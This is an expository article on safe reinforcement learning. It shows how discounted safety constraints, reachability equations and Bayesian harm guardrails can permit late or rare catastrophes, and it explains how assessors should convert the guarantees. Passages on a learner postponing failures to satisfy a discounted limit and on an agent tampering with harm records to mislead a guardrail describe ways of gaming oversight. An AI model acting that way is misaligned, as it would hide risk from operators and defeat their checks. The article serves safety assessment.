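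### Rewarding postponement

Delaying a failure by *k* steps multiplies its discounted cost by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, every 69 steps of delay halve the cost and every 230 steps cut it to about a tenth. A catastrophe that is certain to happen at step 459 or later has a discounted cost of at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 0.0099, so it meets the 1% limit.

| γ | Effective horizon | Discounted cost of the running agent | Earliest step at which a certain catastrophe meets a 1% limit |
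|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0099 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 46,050 |

A learner under such a limit has a reason to postpone failures when preventing them would reduce its reward. Suppose a controller runs a plant that will be destroyed when its coolant tank runs empty at step 459, and refilling the tank interrupts production. The controller can satisfy the limit without ever refilling the tank. If the same discount applies to the reward, as it often does, production from step 459 onwards makes up only 1% of the discounted total. The controller would therefore refill the tank only if the production lost to the interruption was less than 1% of that total.

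Applying the limit in every state the system reaches would rule this out, because the discounted cost rises to 0.99 one step before the tank runs dry. It would not affect the running agent, whose discounted cost is 0.0099 in every working state, including the one just before it fails.

A discounted limit does still guarantee something about timing. A lemma in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a discounted safety score into a lower bound on the average time to failure. For a failure that costs 1, it becomes

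average time to failure ≥ ln V / ln γ

With V at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the average time to failure is at least 458 steps. This bound is loose for the running agent, whose true average is 10,000 steps, but tight for the plant, whose average is within one step of it. A guaranteed average of 458 steps is of little use to an operator who needs 10,000 safe steps.

### How long a discounted limit protects

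A discounted limit also bounds the probability of failing by a given step. Any failure up to step *n* has a discounted cost of at least γⁿ, so if the expected discounted cost is at most *d*,

P(failure by step n) ≤ d / γⁿ

With *d* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.7% at step 100 and 10% at step 230. From step 459 on, it is vacuous because it exceeds 100%.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) takes the requirement that a system stay in a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ and replaces it with a constraint on the discounted time spent there. For a task of fixed length without discounting, a suitably tightened constraint guarantees safety for the whole task. For a continuing task with discounting, it guarantees safety only up to a chosen step T. In the discounted case, the tightened constraint simplifies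 to a limit of δγᵀ on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps.

The window can be arbitrarily long, as Paternain and colleagues say, but the limit shrinks exponentially as the window grows. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.0037 at T = 100 and 0.0000004 at T = 1,000. To ensure that some policy can meet the constraint, the theorem assumes there is one whose chance of *ever* leaving the safe set is at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ. That is about 4 in 100,000 for the shorter window and 4 in a billion for the longer one. People could show that such a policy exists for only a few real systems.

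They also discuss the random stop, but their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ, apparently because it uses the probability of stopping at step *t* instead of the probability of still running. The extra factor doesn't affect which policy is best, but an assessor who used the formula to set a threshold would be off by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

### The Caltech bound

The most direct calculation of the gap comes from Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This Caltech group trains control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The wanted property is that the robot stays within a safe set at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ. Their constraint spreads the tolerance δ evenly over the T + 1 steps and then discounts both sides. If U is 1 at an unsafe step and 0 at a safe one, it requires

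E[Σ γᵗ Uₜ] ≤ (δ / (T + 1)) Σ γᵗ

where both sums run from 0 to T. Without discounting, the right-hand side is simply δ and the wanted property follows. With discounting, Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker limit:

P(any unsafe step) ≤ δ κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ)

The probability of any unsafe step up to T is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in that period. Each step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so this expected number is at most the discounted count divided by γᵀ. Substituting the constraint's limit on the discounted count gives the bound δκ(γ).

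The factor κ(γ) is 1 when γ = 1 and grows quickly once T exceeds the effective horizon. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99:

| T | κ(γ) | Guaranteed limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 3.22 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 6.45 | 6.4% |
| 500 | 30.2 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 2,314 | vacuous |

The limit passes 100% at T = 644. A better proof could not tighten it, because a policy that is unsafe only at the last step, with probability δκ(γ), satisfies the constraint exactly.

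At T = 1,000, a policy that is certain to be unsafe for one step at step 688 satisfies a constraint that was meant to keep the chance of any violation to 1%. In the group's formulation, each safe step earns a small credit of δ/(T + 1). The early credits count almost in full, while the violation at step 688 counts for only 0.1% of its face value. An irreversible failure has to come later to pass, because the robot then pays for every remaining unsafe step, but a certain one at step 981 still satisfies the constraint. (These figures are for the basic form of the cost. The smoothed form that the group uses in training gives less credit near the edge of the safe set, so it is at least as strict.)

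Mestres and colleagues describe the violation caused by discounting as being of order δT(1 − γ). This holds for a fixed T as γ approaches 1, but it is misleading as an estimate for a particular γ, so an assessor should calculate κ(γ) itself. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the expression equals 0.1 (ten extra percentage points of risk), whereas the exact excess, δ(κ(γ) − 1), is 23.

They correct this by dividing the tolerance by κ(γ). The desired property then holds exactly, so the simplification becomes sound. The right-hand side of the corrected constraint is δγᵀ, the same limit that Paternain and colleagues reached, and it is very strict for a long run. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with a constant risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step would stay within the original tolerance, but the corrected constraint allows only about 4 in a billion per step.

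Setting γ to 1 would remove the discount, but Mestres and colleagues report that γ below 1, together with the smoothed cost, worked better in their experiments. When they tried constraining the probability of a violation directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. These are reasonable grounds for training with a discount, but they do not make the resulting guarantee stronger.

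The experiments used ten-second episodes, which are 500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected theorem would guarantee a failure probability of at most 30% for the humanoid and would give no guarantee for the drone. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved. In their simulations, the share of episodes with at least one violation was much lower than under standard training without a constraint. That share counts late violations as much as early ones, so it is better evidence about a ten-second run than the discounted theorem.

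### Converting a threshold

People usually state a safety requirement as a rate or a count, and a discounted constraint needs a different number. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, set out a common conversion. If at most a fraction *r* of steps may be dangerous in an episode of N steps, the limit on discounted cost is

d = r(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ) ≈ r / (1 − γ)

Their requirement was that at most 10% of actions be dangerous, so with γ = 0.99 they set *d* to 0.1/0.01 = 10.

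Ma and colleagues state that the formula assumes costs arrive evenly. Their episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, ten times the effective horizon, which is long enough for costs to be very uneven. A policy that behaves safely for 230 steps and dangerously for the remaining 770 has a discounted cost just under 10 and passes, although 77% of its actions are dangerous. A policy that takes 11 dangerous actions at the start and none afterwards has a discounted cost of 10.5 and fails, although only 1.1% of its actions are dangerous.

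The conversion caused no obvious trouble in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, who measured the undiscounted rate of dangerous actions on two simulated navigation tasks. Their method averaged 6.4% and 6.1%, and only 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, respectively, exceeded 10%. The obstacles were spread throughout the arena, so the costs probably occurred fairly evenly over each episode. The undiscounted rate would also have revealed a policy that concentrated its dangerous actions late in an episode.

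The conversion also helps with the running agent. The operator's tolerance of about one failure in a million steps converts to a discounted limit of 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The agent's discounted cost of 0.0099 is 99 times that limit, so applying the converted limit correctly rules the agent out. The original mistake was using the 1% as the discounted limit without converting it. But even the converted limit allows a catastrophe that is certain to happen at step 917 or later, because the conversion assumes that risk is spread evenly across steps.

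### An argument that discounting is conservative

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a discounted constraint can be stricter than the property it replaces. Their system learns to recommend sepsis treatments from hospital records, without experimenting on patients. A classifier flags any combination of patient state and treatment that is too unlike the records. They want the probability of no flags in the first H steps to be at least 1 − β. Their constraint instead limits the expected discounted number of flags over an endless run to at most β.

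Their proof compares that discounted number with the undiscounted number of flags up to step H. Discounting makes the early flags count for less, but the endless sum also includes flags after H. Yan and colleagues claim that with γ close enough to 1, the later flags add more than discounting takes away from the early ones, so the discounted number is larger. Keeping it below β would then keep the real risk below β.

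That step needs flags after H. If a run can contain only one flag, and it comes before H, no later flags offset the loss from discounting, so the discounted number is always the smaller. For example, a 1.5% chance of a single flag at step 50 has a discounted cost of 0.0091 at γ = 0.99, which passes a 1% limit. The policy fails at γ = 0.999, but for any γ below 1, a policy whose risk is only slightly above the limit still passes. This case is realistic in a hospital, because a patient who dies or leaves intensive care soon after the flag may have no later flags.

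The argument does work for violations that persist. A violation that starts at step *h* and never ends has a discounted cost of γʰ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 up to step 458 at γ = 0.99, so the discounted constraint is conservative over that period. For a single flag, the error is small if H is short compared with the effective horizon, since the true probability cannot exceed β/γᴴ. The lemma includes neither restriction, and the paper's guarantee that treatment stays close to the records for H steps depends on the lemma.

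A further gap separates the learned model of patients from real ones. Yan and colleagues call their argument for bridging this gap heuristic, and say only that it is reasonable to expect the inequality to hold. An assessor should therefore treat the conservative reading as a plausible design rule for persistent violations, not as a theorem about patients.

### Comparing the discount with the deployment

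The discount is often easy to miss because it may appear only in the definition of the Markov decision process or in a table of training settings. Costs may have a different discount from rewards. Ma and colleagues list the two separately, though both are 0.99. An assessor also needs to know whether the constraint multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which changes the meaning of the threshold, and whether the code matches the theorem. Mestres and colleagues, for instance, leave the discount weighting out of one part of their training calculation, as practitioners commonly do, and acknowledge that this introduces bias.

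The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the policy acts. A horizon of 100 steps would be two seconds for the humanoid, whose policy acts 50 times a second, and one second for the drone, whose policy acts 100 times a second. In a system that acts this quickly, even a discount factor close to 1 can give little weight to failures more than a few seconds away.

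The assessor can then divide the length of the deployment by the effective horizon. For a failure that happens at most once, the real probability can be up to 1/γⁿ times the discounted limit. That factor is about 2.7 if the deployment is as long as the effective horizon, 20 if it is three times as long, and more than 20,000 if it is ten times as long. For the operator's 10,000 steps, γ = 0.9999 and a discounted limit of 0.0037 would guarantee that the real probability is at most 1%. With γ = 0.99, the limit would have to be about 2 in 10⁴⁶, which is too small for any test to confirm.

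Raising γ makes the planning algorithm converge more slowly. To give the humanoid an effective horizon of one hour, or 180,000 steps, γ would have to be about 0.999994. Value iteration would then need about 1.8 million sweeps to reduce the error as much as 1,000 sweeps do at 0.99. A supplier may reasonably prefer to train with a smaller γ and demonstrate safety separately. About 300 full-length runs under deployment conditions without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per run is below 1%, whatever discount the supplier used in training.

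## Discounted objectives designed to keep the original property

Training with one discount and demonstrating safety separately takes extra work. Several research groups have therefore looked for a discounted objective that is easy to learn but still shows whether a system can avoid failure forever.

### Reading safety from a sign

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds the states from which a system can avoid failure. It uses a margin g, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. A typical margin is a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. The value V of a state is the smallest margin the system will have from then on under the best policy. The system can avoid failure if V is positive, but not if V is negative. A failure a million steps away lowers V as much as an immediate one.

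The standard way to calculate V divides the possible states into a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Reinforcement learning can handle more because it estimates V from sampled steps.

Without discounting, the equation to solve is

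V = min(g, best next V)

where "best next V" is the highest value among the states the system can move to. The equation for the waiting agent again has many solutions, here any number up to 1 if its margin is 1. As Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, the calculation therefore gives the right answer only from a suitable starting guess. An exact calculation can start from V = g. A learner works from noisy estimates, and an estimate that is too low may never recover.

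### The common discounted equation

The usual remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

V = (1 − γ)g + γ min(g, best next V)

This equation has one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any start. But the solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable, irreversible failure, where it becomes −1. At the failure V is −1, and each step further back moves V closer to 1 by a factor of γ. The value *k* steps before the failure is therefore

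V = 1 − 2γᵏ

At γ = 0.99 this is positive once *k* reaches 69, so a state 69 or more steps from certain failure counts as safe. The threshold is 69 because, with the random stop from the previous section, about half of runs end within that many steps and so never reach the failure.

The cut-off also depends on the scale of the margin. If the margin is *a* before the failure and −*b* at it, then V = a − (a + b)γᵏ. With *a* = 1, a state counts as safe if it is at least 10 steps before a shallow failure at −0.1, or at least 459 steps before one at −99. An assessor should therefore ask for the margin function as well as the discount. A margin that falls gradually gives earlier warning, but some failures, like the running agent's, happen without warning.

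Papers that use this equation generally justify it by its limit as γ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value in this limit, and describes raising γ to 1 during training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe set as the states where V is at least 0 "under γ → 1". The limit is correct, but when a system is trained at a fixed γ, the sign of V at each state depends on that γ. With margins of 1 and −1, recognising failures up to 10,000 steps away requires γ above about 0.99993. If training ends with γ at exactly 1, the equation regains its intended meaning but no longer guarantees convergence.

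Random transitions add a second problem. Rao and colleagues average V over the possible next states, so a positive value does not mean that the system avoids failure. For the running agent, with the same two margins, V is 0.98 at γ = 0.99 and turns negative only when γ exceeds about 0.9999. Other risks leave V positive even as γ approaches 1. In that limit, a state with a 40% chance of irreversible failure at the next step, and permanent safety otherwise, has a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

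Akametalu and colleagues offer a partial repair for a closely related form, which gives the same 1 − 2γᵏ in the example. They acknowledge that no single threshold on their value identifies the unsafe states exactly, and that a threshold of zero misses some. If the system always reaches its smallest margin within *n* steps, however, treating every state with a value up to

L(1 − γⁿ)

as unsafe misses none, where L is the largest possible margin. This makes the simplification sound, but it also rejects safe states. At γ = 0.99 and *n* = 200, with L = 1, it rejects every state whose present margin is below 0.87. Akametalu and colleagues tested the method on a simple system with *n* equivalent to two seconds and discounts that took five or ten seconds to reduce a weight to 37%, so the correction was small.

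### Multiplying the margin by a decaying factor

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount in a way that preserves the sign. In discrete steps, their value for avoiding failure is

V = the best achievable minimum, over all steps t, of γᵗ g(t)

Multiplying a margin by a positive factor does not change its sign, so the minimum is negative exactly when some margin along the run is negative, however late it occurs. El-Hajj and colleagues also prove that the matching update shrinks errors by a constant factor each time, so it has a unique solution. The proofs cover systems without randomness.

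El-Hajj and colleagues build on *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) and describe their value function as the same one, but the exponents have opposite signs. In the 2021 version, the factor grows with delay and the horizon is finite. That version also preserves the sign, even under worst-case bounded disturbances, and the effect of a late failure does not shrink. It is designed to let a controller approach the boundary of the safe region gradually instead of forbidding any approach. A growing factor would enlarge errors in a learning update, so the 2021 version does not supply the convergence guarantee that El-Hajj and colleagues wanted.

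*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a similar result for a value that adds up a running cost. When costs are never negative, a limit of exactly zero rules out every costly outcome, even with discounting, as it does with the rectified costs for language models.

With margins of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, the two equations compare as follows.

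| Steps before failure | Common equation | Decaying margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| 69 | 0.0003 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| 459 | 0.98 | −0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | −0.00004 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The decaying margin has the right sign in every row, but late failures are hard to distinguish from no failure. If the learned value is too high by 0.01, it has the wrong sign for every failure from step 459 onwards. Recognising a failure 10,000 steps away would require an error below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is still better than the common equation, which gives the wrong sign for failures from step 69 onwards even when the value is learned without error.

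A larger γ helps up to a point. If each update has an error of at most *e*, the learned value can be wrong by as much as e/(1 − γ), by a classical result that Akametalu and colleagues quote. Guaranteeing the right sign *n* steps before a failure therefore requires

e < (1 − γ)γⁿ

The right-hand side is largest when γ = n/(n + 1), which makes the effective horizon about as long as the deployment. The permitted error per update is then about 0.37/*n*. For 10,000 steps, γ is 0.9999 and the error must be below 37 in a million. A supplier who relies on the sign should be able to show an error bound of that size. El-Hajj and colleagues do not have one for neural networks, and they say it is an open question whether their learned version converges at all.

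### When the value is exactly zero

In the last row of the table, a permanently safe state has a value of 0 even though its margin never falls below 1. The factor γᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the smallest product of γᵗ and the margin does too. Over an infinite horizon with bounded margins, every safe state has a value of 0 and every unsafe state has a negative value.

Over an infinite horizon, the test for whether a state can reach a given set must therefore be V < 0, because V ≤ 0 holds everywhere. El-Hajj and colleagues first describe the states that can reach the set as those with V ≤ 0, but their formal proposition uses V < 0. Any error that pushes a safe state's computed value below zero, however small, also makes that state look unsafe.

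The starting guess also matters again. If a safe state starts at −1, its value after *n* updates is −γⁿ. This approaches zero but stays negative after any finite number of updates, so the sign test never gives the right answer. Starting from zero or above avoids the problem in an exact calculation, but one of the main reasons for discounting was to avoid having to choose the starting guess carefully.

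The experiments barely test this weakness. El-Hajj and colleagues trained a network for a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle, and the network's boundary between safe and unsafe states closely matched a conventional solution. The car travels at one metre per second, and with the listed turning rate and obstacle size, any collision it cannot avoid happens within about a second. Their discount reduces a margin only to 37% of its size in that time, so the network never had to detect a failure far in the future.

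A finite horizon keeps the values of safe states away from zero. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* includes an optional decaying margin of this kind. If the margin before decay is always 1, a safe state with K steps left has a value of γᴷ, which is 0.37 for 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This value shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows, and it doesn't cover steps beyond the horizon.

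### Requiring the system to arrive somewhere

Discounting can be conservative if the requirement is to reach a target without failing on the way. Hsu and colleagues prove that for this "reach-avoid" problem, the system can succeed from every state their discounted equation accepts, for any γ below 1. They note that the safety-only equation lacks this property. The random stop again explains the difference, because a run that stops early counts as a success when the task is only to avoid failure, but usually counts as not having arrived when the system must reach a target. At γ = 0.99, with margins like those above, the equation rejects a state 69 steps from the target even if the route is safe.

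This guarantee applies to the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues trained neural networks and checked how often a predicted success failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game. For the cars, they then ignored the predicted values and simulated the learned policy forward from each state, which reduced false successes to zero by construction, provided the simulator is accurate.

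Reaching a target safely ensures safety afterwards only if the system can remain safe there. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a target with a controller that provably keeps the system inside it. They train a backup policy to reach the target using a discounted "safe-arrival" value, and prove that discounting does not change the set of states from which the system can arrive safely. An arrival in the distant future still contributes very little to this value, so learning errors could hide it. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends on simulating the backup policy, not on the learned value.

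### Requirements in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on endless runs. It can express "never enter the failed state" or "always eventually return to the charger", which means that however long the system has been running, another visit is still to come. A policy's score is the probability that its run meets the requirement. (Some methods replace this with a smoothed numerical score, which is a separate simplification.)

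In general, no learner can guarantee that a number of samples fixed in advance will probably be enough to find a nearly optimal policy for a requirement over an infinite horizon. Suppose an agent must keep pressing one of two buttons. One is harmless, and each press of the other has a one in a million chance of causing irreversible failure. The learner does not know which is which, and may restart after a failure during training. In 10,000 training presses, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. The data then look the same whichever button is dangerous, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong and keeps pressing that button, it is certain to fail eventually, while the other button would never have caused a failure.

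More training does not solve the problem, because for any fixed number of presses, a danger can be rare enough to go unseen. A similar argument applies to "eventually reach the goal" when one button has a tiny chance of success and the other has none. The guarantee is possible for every environment of a given size only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement.

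If we assume that any dangerous button has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure on each press, about 30,000 failure-free presses are again enough to judge a button safe. An assessor should look for a minimum probability like this in any theorem about learning "never" from samples, and ask what evidence supports that minimum.

Discounted versions of temporal logic give later events less weight and allow the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, events after step 459 change the score by less than 0.01 in total, so a learner can estimate the score to that accuracy from finite runs. But pressing the dangerous button forever lowers the discounted score for "never fail" by only about 0.0001. A learner that does this is still within 0.01 of the best score and so satisfies its guarantee. Discounting makes the requirement learnable by changing it into one for which the two buttons are almost equally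 good.

### Undiscounted safety with discounted reward

A shield blocks actions that would break a safety requirement. It lets a designer discount the reward, which keeps learning manageable, without discounting safety. Yun and colleagues do this for systems with known, deterministic behaviour. Their policy maximises a discounted reward but may take only actions from which a backup policy can still reach a safe target within a fixed time. Because the system can stay in the target indefinitely, a check over a finite period supports a guarantee with no time limit. In simulated lane-keeping and a looping manoeuvre with a quadrotor, the method was safe in every test and outperformed every method they compared it with.

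When transitions are random, a shield can instead limit the undiscounted probability of ever failing, provided it has the transition probabilities or safe upper bounds on them. A graph search first finds the states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure, which removes the ambiguity that discounting was meant to resolve. The shield can then calculate the lowest achievable risk from every other state and allow an action only if the total risk stays within the operator's limit.

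For the running agent and a 1% limit, such a shield would allow 100 attempts, with a total risk of 0.995%, and then make the agent wait forever. Over 10,000 steps, the shielded agent does about 100 steps of work, compared with an average of about 6,300 without the shield. Its discounted reward at γ = 0.99 is still nearly two-thirds of the unshielded agent's, because discounting gives most of the weight to the early steps. An operator should therefore also ask for the undiscounted amount of work.

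A shield also depends on knowledge that a learner may not have. Yun and colleagues' method needs an accurate model of the system and a proven safe target. It finds the best policy among those the backup can certify, which may be worse than the best safe policy. A probabilistic shield for the agent in the running example would require knowing that proceeding carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. Learning this from experience would take the same 30,000 failure-free attempts, roughly 300 times as many as the shield would then allow.

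## Guarantees that cover one action or a fixed number of steps

A probabilistic shield limits the total risk of a deployment, but many guarantees limit only the risk of the next action or the next H steps. The assessor must then work out the total risk.

### From one action to a whole deployment

Suppose a theorem limits the chance of failure at each action to ε. Adding up the chances over n actions, which is valid however the failures depend on one another, gives the union bound:

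P(any failure) ≤ nε

The compounding formula already used for the running agent is tighter:

P(any failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The compounding formula requires ε to limit the risk of each action given any failure-free history so far, but the actions don't have to be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this conditional risk the hazard. If ε only limits each action's risk averaged over all histories, the assessor has to use the union bound instead.

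The two formulas nearly agree when the total is small. To keep the chance of any failure over a million actions to 1 in 10,000, both require the chance of failure per action to be at most about 1 in 10 billion. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 billion failure-free actions if testing were the only evidence.

For a given failure rate per action, a run is less likely to contain any failure when failures cluster in the same runs. If one deployment in 10,000 has a flaw that makes every action fail, each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and so does the deployment as a whole. If no two failures occur in the same run, the chance of a failure somewhere in n actions is nε, where ε is each action's chance of failing. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that clustering helps when a single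 failure ruins a run, but hurts a redundant system, which fails only when all its parts fail together.

An assessor who has measured how failures cluster can lower the union bound by subtracting the chances that pairs of steps fail together, but subtracting every pair can make the result too low. For two steps, the chance of any failure is exactly the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both fail. For three steps, subtracting all three pairs gives only a lower bound. Suppose each step fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time. Subtracting all the pairs gives 75%, but a system with these figures is certain to fail if every run has either exactly one failed step or three. A valid upper bound subtracts only pairs that link the steps without forming a loop. In this example, that means subtracting two of the three pairs, which gives 100%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk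 Certification* uses a correction of this kind.

Little is known about how strongly failures cluster in language-model agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the earlier context and that one underlying model can cause several safeguards to fail at once. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* says that direct measurements in deployed agents are scarce and reports a small positive correlation between step errors in one of four conditions. Until better measurements exist, the union bound is the safer default.

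Guarantees for H steps add up in the same way, but only if each block of steps starts from a state that the theorem covers. A 1% limit on the chance of failure per 100 steps then allows a 63% chance of failure over 10,000 steps. If the theorem assumes a full battery and a clear road, it covers the second block only if the first ends with both.

### The Bayesian harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proposal for checking single actions, a guardrail that estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. But nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody knows the true theory of how the world works.

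The guardrail starts with a list of candidate theories and a prior probability for each. It uses observations to update the priors to posterior probabilities, which measure how plausible each theory is given the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the guardrail averaged the members' estimates of harm, the others could outvote that member. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but it would let even the least plausible member block every action.

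Their first rule is a compromise. For each proposed action, it uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 98% and predicts harm with probability 0.1%, while another has a posterior of 2% and predicts 50%. The products are about 0.001 and 0.01, so the guardrail uses the 50% estimate. The posterior-weighted average of the two estimates is about 1.1%.

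If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this cautious estimate is at least the true risk once there is enough data. The theorem gives no threshold for how much is enough, so an assessor cannot tell whether a given system has enough data. The assumption about the data is also unrealistic for an agent, whose own actions affect what it observes next.

The second theorem drops that assumption. It uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior.

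The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set forever. In that case, the highest risk estimate from any theory in the set is at least the true risk, at every step and for every action the agent might propose.

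Although the theorem holds at all times at once, it still limits the risk of one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note this themselves: if every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of death over a 25-step episode is about 93%. Allowing for the possibility that the theorem's own guarantee fails, the limit for n actions is

P(any harm) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − C)ⁿ

The operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps could set δ to 0.5% and C to 1 in 2 million. A more flexible option is to add up the cautious estimates for the actions taken and stop before the sum exceeds a set limit. The total risk is then at most δ plus that limit, because the estimates are valid at all steps simultaneously. This lets the agent use more of the limit on a few valuable actions.

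### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent initially treats them as equally likely. A reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the episode, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

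One guardrail was given the true probability of harm, which would not be available in practice. It almost eliminated deaths when the threshold C was small enough. At C = 0.1 deaths were still frequent, because that threshold is too high for 25 actions even when each action's risk is known exactly. Keeping the chance of death over all 25 actions to 1% would require C to be about 0.0004.

The cautious-set guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. At low values it rejected almost every action, which prevented most deaths but earned little reward. At values near 1 it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Since the true list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, the theorem requires α below about 1 in 20,000 for 95% confidence, and gives no guarantee once α reaches 1 in 1,024. In a separate test with larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated risk more often than the theorem required,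 but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The frequent overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so an assessor should ask for a separate error rate for dangerous actions.

### A prior that includes the truth

Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. To choose α, the designer also needs a lower bound on that prior, which is easy to find for the bandit but hard to find for the real world. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 100 bits, α has to be below about 4 in 10³² for 95% confidence. With α that small, the guardrail would have to consider almost every theory that the data had not virtually ruled out.

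An anonymous forum draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the assumption makes the guarantee circular. Confirming that the list contains a theory accurate enough about harm would require checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, so the argument should be judged only on its reasoning. It seems right for open-ended deployments but is too strong for closed ones, such as a machine with a known list of possible faults, where engineers can check the list without first proving the machine safe.

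If the true theory is not on the list, the guardrail can underestimate risk. Suppose it rains on half of all steps, and a recoverable accident happens on 1 in 10,000. The first theory on the list has the right accident rate but puts the chance of rain at 52%. The second is right about rain but puts the accident rate at 1 in a million. Rain is so much more common than accidents that, after 30,000 steps, the data are typically about 500,000 times as likely under the second theory as under the first. The cautious set eventually drops the first theory, whatever the value of α, and the guardrail then underestimates the risk of an accident by a factor of 100. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough to make agents honest if they learn with a mistaken model.

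Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They suggest that bounds based on partial theories might avoid the need for one complete, correct theory. Their open problems include how to limit overcaution, how to calculate the posteriors and find the cautious theory efficiently, how to define harm in natural language, and how to correct for errors in a learned estimator, which an agent might learn to exploit. A co-author's forum post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes the paper as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and notes that it assumes access to the Bayesian oracle.

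A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues show that for small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set until the records first fail. A guardrail that counts tampering as harm could therefore try to block the first attempt.

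In the successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still assume that a correct model is available. They defend this assumption by arguing that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is among the models considered, but a very long theory still starts with a tiny prior probability.

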